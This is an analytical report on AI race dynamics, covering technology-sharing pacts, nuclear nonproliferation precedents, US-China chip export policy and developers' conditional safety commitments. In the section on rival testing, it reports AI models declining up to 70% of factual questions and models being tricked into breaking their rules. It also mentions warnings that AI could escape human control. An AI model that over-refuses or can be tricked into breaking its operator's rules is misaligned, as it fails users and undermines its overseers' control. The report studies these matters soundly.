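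Under the proposed pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology for free. If either side breaks the pact, both return to racing permanently.

Whether both would accept depends on the size of the gap. In one illustration, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of yielding a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period and has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning the race is worth 1 in every later period, and losing it costs 4.

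| Leader's head start | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts the pact | Would share | Pact |
| 3 or more | Accepts the pact | Refuses to share | Race |

A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race, and a leader three steps ahead has too little to fear from it. A leader so far ahead that it cannot lose gains 0.45 per period by withholding one discovery, which is the half of the benefit it would have given away. With each period's benefits worth 0.95 of the previous period's, that adds up to 8.55. The leader would lose only about 6.4 from the race that follows, through the laggard's accidents and slightly faster progress, so it breaks the pact. A leader two steps ahead also faces a real risk of losing the final prize, which makes sharing worthwhile.

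Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It appears when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. If they are worth very little (below about 0.33 per period with these numbers), a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, it would keep going, but the leader would offer a deal to even a very distant laggard to avoid its accidents. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, no gap allows a deal. The stakes also have to be high. When losing the race means a loss of 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader never offers it.

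Sharing can also help the laggard catch up. If the leader cannot see what the laggard is doing, the laggard can take the technology and continue its research in secret. It then never falls further behind and may overtake the leader. A leader that expects this will refuse the pact. The pact can still survive without monitoring if the breakthrough is probably far off or if accidents are likely or severe, because secret research is then not worthwhile. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology until it has caught up, so helping such a rival could bring the danger sooner.

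Money has the advantage of teaching the laggard nothing. But a laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind every year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will not agree. Shared technology avoids the problem because the laggard could still resume the race. Its advantage over money is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far away. In other cases, only money works.

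The model has two players and no war or sabotage, and it assumes that both sides can measure a "unit" of knowledge. It also assumes that the technology the leader shares is a step toward the breakthrough. Nuclear history offers evidence on how dangerous it is to share such technology.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued that peaceful nuclear help made countries more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that even training scientists had this effect, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" help does not exist.

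In an earlier version of the analysis, his 2008 dissertation *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann estimated that each additional agreement raised a country's yearly risk of starting a weapons programme by about 11%. Having a long-standing rival raised it by 868%. Argentina went from 15 agreements in 1968 to 23 in 1978, the year it began its programme. Fuhrmann calculated that this raised its risk by 88%, but the increase would be about 130% if the effects compound, as they do in this type of statistical model. The evidence is not especially strong, since some of the main results are significant only at the 10% level.

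Four scholars responded in the same journal, in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010). One, Matthew Kroenig, had already traced the danger to a narrower kind of help: weapons-grade material, bomb designs, and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. In the dissertation's own test, this sensitive help raised the yearly chance of getting the bomb almost eightfold. Ordinary agreements still had an effect when Fuhrmann controlled for sensitive help, though it was again significant only at the 10% level.

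A later study, Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), points the other way. Miller looked at countries with power reactors rather than at agreements, because more than 20 countries signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor.

| | Fuhrmann's dissertation | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as civilian nuclear activity | Each cooperation agreement | A power reactor running or under construction |
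| Effect on starting a weapons programme | 11% higher risk per agreement | 40% higher odds, which could be chance |
| A stronger influence | A long-standing rival: 868% higher risk | Industrial capacity: about 7 times the odds |
| Effect on getting the bomb | 12% higher risk per agreement | 4 of 9 with a power programme succeeded, 3 of 8 without |

Before Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, countries with reactors running or under construction started weapons programmes in 0.51% of country-years, and other countries in 0.20%. The higher rate comes from only four cases in 780 country-years. One of the four is Iran, whose power programme was dormant when its weapons programme began, and without Iran the difference is no longer close to statistical significance. With so few cases, Miller's data cannot rule out a modest effect, but they give little support to a large one.

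Miller suggests two reasons why power reactors did not lead to more bombs. The first is that reactors attract attention, so American intelligence underestimated weapons programmes in 15% of its assessments of countries with a power programme, against 52% for other countries. It also overestimated them far more often in countries with a power programme, so it was more alarmed rather than more accurate. The second is dependence. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had working power programmes, so most of them had a lot to lose from sanctions. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear programme in 1977, most said that Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme under similar pressure from the United States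 and Canada. In both cases the United States could also threaten to withdraw military protection, so fuel was not the only source of pressure.

France, India, Pakistan and South Africa acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear power programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right because they measure different things. The reactor behind India's 1974 test was a research reactor, so it supports Fuhrmann's argument but does not count in Miller's. Israel, which had no power programme, got a reactor and a plutonium plant with French help. Training and research equipment give a country knowledge it keeps, whereas a power station that runs on imported fuel gives its supplier continuing influence. A supplier that wants restraint should therefore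 prefer to offer things the recipient will keep needing.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze the reactors and reprocessing plant that could give it plutonium. In return, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would supply fuel oil and build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons and would need imported fuel.

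| Step | Who had to act | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the plutonium programme under inspection | North Korea | Within a month | Done in 1994, and kept until December 2002 |
| Deliver 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | The consortium | Until the first reactor ran | Often late, and stopped after November 2002 |
| Ease trade restrictions | United States | Within three months | Small steps in 1995, larger ones in 2000 |
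| Finish two light-water reactors | The consortium | 2003 | Main construction began in 2002, and work stopped in 2003 |
| Account fully for past nuclear activity | North Korea | Before key reactor parts arrived | Never done |
| Dismantle the old plants | North Korea | When the new reactors were finished | Never done |

North Korea had to act first, but it only had to shut down facilities. The steps it could not easily undo came at the end, after the consortium had delivered. This order protected North Korea from being cheated, and it meant that any delay in building the reactors also delayed what Washington most wanted.

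Two weeks after the signing, the Republicans won control of Congress. Many of them opposed the deal, and disputes over money delayed the oil deliveries. Planning, financing and quarrels between the two Koreas slowed work on the reactors. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to the bomb. They said it had admitted this, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006, after the consortium had abandoned the new reactors.

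Each side has some grounds to blame the other. The reactors were already years late when the dispute over enrichment began, but a secret enrichment programme was a serious breach regardless of the delay. The freeze still stopped North Korea from producing new plutonium for eight years and kept its two larger reactors unfinished. The deal was a poor test of whether dependence on imported fuel restrains a state, because North Korea never received a new reactor.

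### The 2015 deal with Iran

Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped its most advanced enrichment in return for limited relief from sanctions, including access to some of its frozen money. Iran reached the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015.

Iran again had to act first, and this time it had to do much more. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It also poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, which is enough for power stations, whereas a bomb needs about 90%. The other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions on the day in January 2016 when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps.

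Sanctions relief formally arrived on schedule, but the benefits came more slowly than Iran expected. The United States kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and other matters, and large European banks avoided business with Iran for fear of American penalties.

The United States stopped first, when President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions later that year, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Iran could not have met these objections by complying better, because they were objections to the deal itself. The European parties stayed in but could not make up for the lost trade. Iran waited a year and then broke the limits one at a time, reaching 60% enrichment in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the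 United States bombed its nuclear sites.

Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, deplores Iran's policy of advertising its nuclear progress while denying that it wanted a bomb, according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*. But he does not endorse American and Israeli claims that Iran was about to build one.

The American promise in each deal lacked the force of a treaty, so a new president could abandon it without asking Congress. One deal offered reactors, which are slow to deliver, and the other offered relief from sanctions, which a government can grant or withdraw with a signature. Access to a hosted AI model is much more like relief from sanctions.

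### What carries over to AI

A provider has more control over a hosted model than a fuel supplier has over a reactor. A power reactor usually runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, which gives its owner time to negotiate or find another supplier, whereas a provider can cut off access to a hosted model within minutes. The kind of dependence that restrained Taiwan would therefore be stronger with AI, provided the recipient relied on the model. But recipients know this too, and after the Iran deal a state would have good reason to ask for more than a promise before giving up a weapons programme or a large data centre in return for access.

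A country that wants to copy an enrichment plant needs years of work and specialised parts, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in hours. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with a state's records, but they cannot prove that a government has kept no copy of a file. If a recipient left an AI agreement, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could keep the shared model.

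This makes hosted access safer to offer, but perhaps a weaker reward for restraint. Stafford and Trager mention it in a footnote as another way to compensate a laggard, since it gives the use of a technology without the knowledge behind it, but they do not model it. If it works like money, it has the same flaw. The laggard stops its own research, falls further behind and has nothing left to bargain with when the provider changes its mind. A middle course would be to hand over the weights of older models, as Country B's provider might, but on a fixed schedule like the pact in their model.

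An AI agreement would also lack a clear line between peaceful and military use. Uranium enriched to 3.67% is reactor fuel, and inspectors can measure the enrichment. But a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's. Inspectors would have more success with the large data centres that Katzke and Futerman propose monitoring, or the chips that Belfield proposes offering as a reward, which are physical objects like reactors.

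Country B would probably get little from such a bargain. The superpowers were especially anxious to bring in states that could have built a bomb within a decade, so those states could demand something in return. B has no frontier developer, so promising not to build a frontier model would not address anything that worries the provider. It has more to offer if it hosts large data centres or if careless use of AI there could harm other countries, since the leader in the model also makes concessions to avoid accidents.

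Some knowledge may be worth sharing unconditionally. During the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing safety knowledge about AI would likewise signal a wish to cooperate, and that if one state found a good solution, others would probably adopt it. These locks do not make a warhead more powerful, but methods for controlling an AI model can also make it more useful, so a provider would have to check each method before giving it to a rival.

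Supply conditions also work only while buyers have few alternatives. The United States is no longer a leading exporter of reactors, and CNAS, an American security think tank, judges that the country's ability to use nuclear sales against proliferation is declining. In AI, buyers can already turn to Chinese open-weight models, so they have less reason to accept restraint in return for American access.

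## Offers of AI technology between the United States and China

The United States wants restraint on AI from China more than from any other country. That restraint is also the hardest to obtain in exchange for technology, because China builds strong models and makes its own AI chips. Washington has offered China chips but not frontier models. Since 2025 it has blocked and then allowed sales of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the more powerful H200. The conditions on these sales concern money, security and American supply, and none requires China to limit its AI.

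### The H20 and H200 sales

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales, but in July it reversed itself and promised licences, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that month that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

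On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, hidden functions that might let an outsider track or disable a chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Beijing later stopped its biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and claimed that Chinese chips were now as capable.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but about six times as powerful as the H20. In January the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, stopped refusing such sales by default and began judging them case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register, the exporter must certify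 that American customers have enough supply, that production for China will not use up factory capacity they need, that the buyer has adequate security procedures, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers. The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

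Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months with the related argument that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors.

Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Reports in January and March 2026 that Beijing had approved imports proved premature. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

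In August, Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 chips that they could use only in Hong Kong, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). By early November, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

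### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies can still apply for H200s under the January policy. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), Trump said on 20 November that only "older chips" should go to China. He said he would also accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

Renting advanced American chips abroad has become harder for Chinese companies. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could use these chips in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers and operators need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 750 H200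 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres as one and also counts access through an intermediary. The rule applies to chips already abroad if their operator later takes on such customers. Operators that already serve them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not been enforced.

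BIS described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more hawkish. A Chinese buyer therefore has to guess both what the current rules permit and which department will prevail next year.

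### Why Beijing held the chips back

The most specific public objection from a Chinese authority is still the regulator's 2025 question about backdoors in the H20. After the November rule, the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures but named none. Most other accounts of Beijing's motives come from unnamed sources or analysts, and they support four explanations.

The Chinese government reportedly worries that H200 chips could have hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through the United States before delivery. Reports in January said it would keep them out of the armed forces, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. Confining the first deliveries to Hong Kong is consistent with this concern.

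China may fear dependence on American technology. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again within about three months, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said publicly that dependence was the aim. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), said that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

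Support for domestic chipmakers would explain a reported plan to make companies buy some Chinese chips along with their H200s. That support has had some success. The developer Zhipu has opened a one-gigawatt data centre without any Nvidia chips.

The fourth explanation is bargaining. In the trade truce of late 2025, China suspended new controls on rare earths while the United States delayed a rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. China could also trade permission to import H200s, which would bring money to both Nvidia and the US Treasury. Reuters' sources said changes on the American side had prompted the guidance of spring 2026, but did not make clear what those changes were.

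The four explanations predict different things about the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

| If Beijing's main motive is | It should release the chips |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the chips | After Chinese engineers have inspected them, and never to sensitive users |
| Fear of dependence | In return for guaranteed long-term supply, with a cap on their share of each buyer's computing power |
| Support for domestic makers | When Chinese factories cannot meet demand, whatever Washington does |
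| Bargaining | As part of a deal, for example in return for looser limits on renting |

Concerns about dependence and domestic industry best fit the record so far. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 without trading the chips for anything, which makes bargaining a less likely motive, although Beijing may be saving the issue for January, when the trade truce expires. Distrust explains the limits on users, but it doesn't explain well why Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad, where a backdoor could expose their data just as easily.

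The November rule will be a better test of Beijing's motives because it closes much of the rental market. If Beijing lets the H200s in, it was probably managing a shortage to benefit its own industry. If it keeps them out while its developers are short of chips, it becomes more likely that Beijing fears dependence or the chips themselves. The result will be clearer if Washington makes no other concession meanwhile.

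Beijing could learn little from the offer of H200s about whether the United States wanted stable trade or leverage. A government with either aim would have made such an offer, because the United States earned a quarter of the proceeds, gave up only an older product and could change the terms at will.

### Access in return for limits

The proposed safety treaties would require much more of China than the chip sales did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would set a threshold for training computation. Developers that exceeded it would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risk unacceptable.

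States would agree in advance to stop under certain conditions, and a government that doubts the danger would give up little by signing. The institutes would then have the difficult task of deciding when those conditions hold. China was not among the ten founding members of the institutes' existing international network in November 2024. It would have reason to refuse the agreement unless its own experts helped to judge American models as well as Chinese ones.

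Other proposals add a reward or a threat to attract outsiders. Trager and colleagues use access to markets, and Belfield uses access to the most advanced chips. MacAskill offers cheap models and a share of the profits, and countries that refuse would lose AI trade.

The H200 sales suggest that these rewards would not appeal to China in their current form. Beijing has kept out most of a large shipment of chips offered without requiring restraint in return, so it is unlikely to accept limits on training to get the same chips. The newest chips might tempt it, but Trump has ruled them out. Threats of exclusion also work less well on China, which has its own chips and models, than on Country B, which has neither.

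Even an attractive reward would have to be credible. If China lost 6 units of value by keeping to the limits and gained 10 from the promised access, it would need to be more than 60% confident that the United States would deliver, and more confident still if delivery were delayed. The United States loosened or tightened its rules on computing power for China four times between April 2025 and November 2026. A treaty might be more credible than export licences, because a president can change licensing policy alone. The nuclear deal with Iran shows that an agreement short of a treaty does not protect against such unilateral changes.

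Chip sales would also be an incomplete way to check compliance. An exporter knows roughly where its chips went, but Zhipu's data centre would not appear in any American sales record. China has also built a supercomputer, LineShine, that runs entirely on ordinary processors. Inspectors would need Chinese declarations of domestic chips, satellite images of large data centres, and access to the sites. The United States would have to open its own sites in return.

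### How China received the call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development of frontier models and tighter controls on chip sales to China. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the slowdown.

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

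Chinese state media were harsher. The Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that aimed to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the editorial argued Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. China Daily compared the American companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

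Two Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) also suggested a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation once people see its product as decisive for national security. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) observed that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing new models.

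The containment charge is largely accurate, since Amodei wrote that his measures should widen America's lead over the next three to five years. The exclusion charge is weaker, since he also wrote that pacing development worldwide would require cooperation with China. But the order of the steps matters. Stafford and Trager's pact compensates the laggard for holding back, whereas the September call asked China to accept a wider gap and offered nothing in return. Lee asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power.

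Two weeks earlier, on 30 August, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had written that there could be no "substantive" talks until Washington showed that American developers had to follow the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post was not a government statement. The external auditors that American companies promised the White House on 3 December might partly meet this condition, if Beijing trusted auditors hired by the companies.

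Chinese sources have still been willing to discuss the risks. Chinese standards officials have written that AI may escape human control and needs monitoring, and China Daily's article recommended the planned safety dialogue with Washington.

### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The May meeting in Beijing produced no signed document on AI. In September, in Washington, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump made clear that this did not include sharing technology, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

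The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced three different accounts of what the leaders had agreed on AI.

| Source | Account |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency | Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |
| Scott Bessent, on CNBC | The leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions |
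| Trump, on 20 November | The two countries will set up "joint guardrails" |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or guardrails. Trump did not give details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the promise will go further than the November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Joe Biden said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Until then, Bessent's version is one side's description of a conversation. Even a confirmed promise would be hard to check, because an inspector cannot easily see whether an officer reviewed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

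Neither side offered the other access to models or chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the American limits on renting took effect on the day of the meeting. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its lead, a conclusion that Trump's own remarks support.

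The incident channel may still prove the most useful result of the three summits, provided both sides use it. A government that reported an embarrassing failure of its own would show good faith more convincingly than a joint statement does, because the report would do it some harm. The stakes would also be small enough for two governments that distrust each other to take the risk, as in the first round of Kydd's game.

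### What China offers

China's proposals focus on sharing capabilities with developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping them build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. At the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community, a shared cloud platform and more cooperation on digital skills, according to The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*. The Global Times counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models.

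China's open models protect recipients from withdrawal better than any offer the United States has published, because a ministry can keep an open model even if its government later votes against China at the United Nations. The ministry also does not need approval as a trusted partner first. China may be sharing models to gain influence, as Americans object, but that does not make the models less useful to their users.

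The other parts of the offer would give recipients less security. A cloud platform on Chinese servers could shut out a user as quickly as an American platform could, and Chinese developers are under no published obligation to release the weights of their next models. A World AI Cooperation Organization would create a membership-style tier only if it gave members a real vote and a right to models or computing power.

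Publishing weights is hard to reverse, which in other circumstances would make it a credible signal of good intentions. But Chinese developers gain users and reputation by publishing, so they would do it even if their motives were purely commercial or political. Open release also conflicts with the treaties described above, because once the weights of a dangerous model are public, neither Beijing nor an international institute can pause its use. An agreement between the two countries would probably have to say which models China may no longer publish, and China would then be giving up its main offer to the developing world for a bargain with Washington.

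## Conditional promises between rival developers

Rival American developers work under the same laws and recruit from the same pool of researchers, so they should find it easier to exchange access than Washington and Beijing do. So far they have given each other little more than a chance to test products already on sale.

### Testing a rival's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models. Each let the other use its API, the interface software uses to send requests to a hosted model, and relaxed some of the filters that would have blocked the tests. Neither shared model weights or training data. Each published its findings on 27 August.

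Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It judged that the reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that they followed their operator's instructions well but were easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

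After the tests but before their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, WIRED reported on 1 August. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products, and the company complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use the API for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and noted that its own API remained open to Anthropic.

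Anthropic gave OpenAI two tiers of access at once, depending on the intended use. Only the provider of a hosted model can do this, and even then the limits are hard to enforce. For example, if a benchmark shows where Claude writes better code, OpenAI can also use the results to decide what to improve in its own models.

The access itself was a weak signal of good faith, because anyone could already buy it. Each company risked more by letting a competitor publish unfavourable results. A competitor has a stronger motive to find faults than an auditor the company pays, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Anthropic's praise for o3 makes its criticism of the other OpenAI models easier to believe.

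### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a far more generous promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

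OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival addresses the right problem, because a developer has less reason to cut corners if it expects its rival to stop racing. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a project was safety-conscious, even though it competes with that project's developer for customers. Outsiders also couldn't check its estimate of the rival's chances of success, which depends on both companies' unreleased models. A rival would find the promise hard to enforce, because OpenAI made it in a statement of principles rather than a contract.

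The suggested trigger has another weakness, especially in a close race. Two developers could each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, because one company's success does not rule out the other's soon afterwards. If both had made OpenAI's promise, each would have a reason to stop and assist the other, and the rule would not determine which should yield. If only OpenAI had made it, it could argue that its rival would not get there first.

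OpenAI's leaders now describe competition differently. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), they wrote that developers must continue to compete while agreeing on common standards, and that they wanted many companies to succeed. This plan is easier to carry out than one that requires a company to stop competing, because each company could comply without deciding that another deserved to win.

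### Clauses that loosen a commitment

The safety policies of the leading developers contain a different kind of conditional promise. Each company promises to protect its models as they become more dangerous, but leaves itself room to do less if its rivals do less.

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, treats the clause as an example of competitive pressure written into a company's own rules.

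Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, argues that some precautions achieve little unless every developer takes them. If one company guards its model weights and another with an equally dangerous model does not, thieves will target the second. Google therefore wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to release a model unless it could guarantee adequate precautions in advance, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming and technology site. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it thinks that it is leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant.

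| Policy | Trigger | Who judges it | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Partly: the release is public, but outsiders see little of the safeguards behind it |
| Google, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google | Partly: outsiders can compare published policies, but not what companies do in practice |
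| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic | Hardly: rivals' best models may be unreleased, and estimates of the risk differ widely |

These clauses address the risk that a careful developer that stops alone may lose its customers and researchers to a careless one without making anybody safer. But when one company uses its clause, it can lead others to use theirs. Suppose three developers have such clauses, and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has cut corners. The chance that at least one loosens its safeguards by mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The others would then have a real reason to loosen theirs.

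Anthropic's trigger can fail in the opposite way, because it applies only if the company is ahead. If three developers with the same rule were equally advanced, and none believed it was leading, none would have to delay, however dangerous their models had become.

### From the July statement to the September essay

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown across the industry, according to The Next Web. Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did the same.

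In July employees of the leading American developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the text with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

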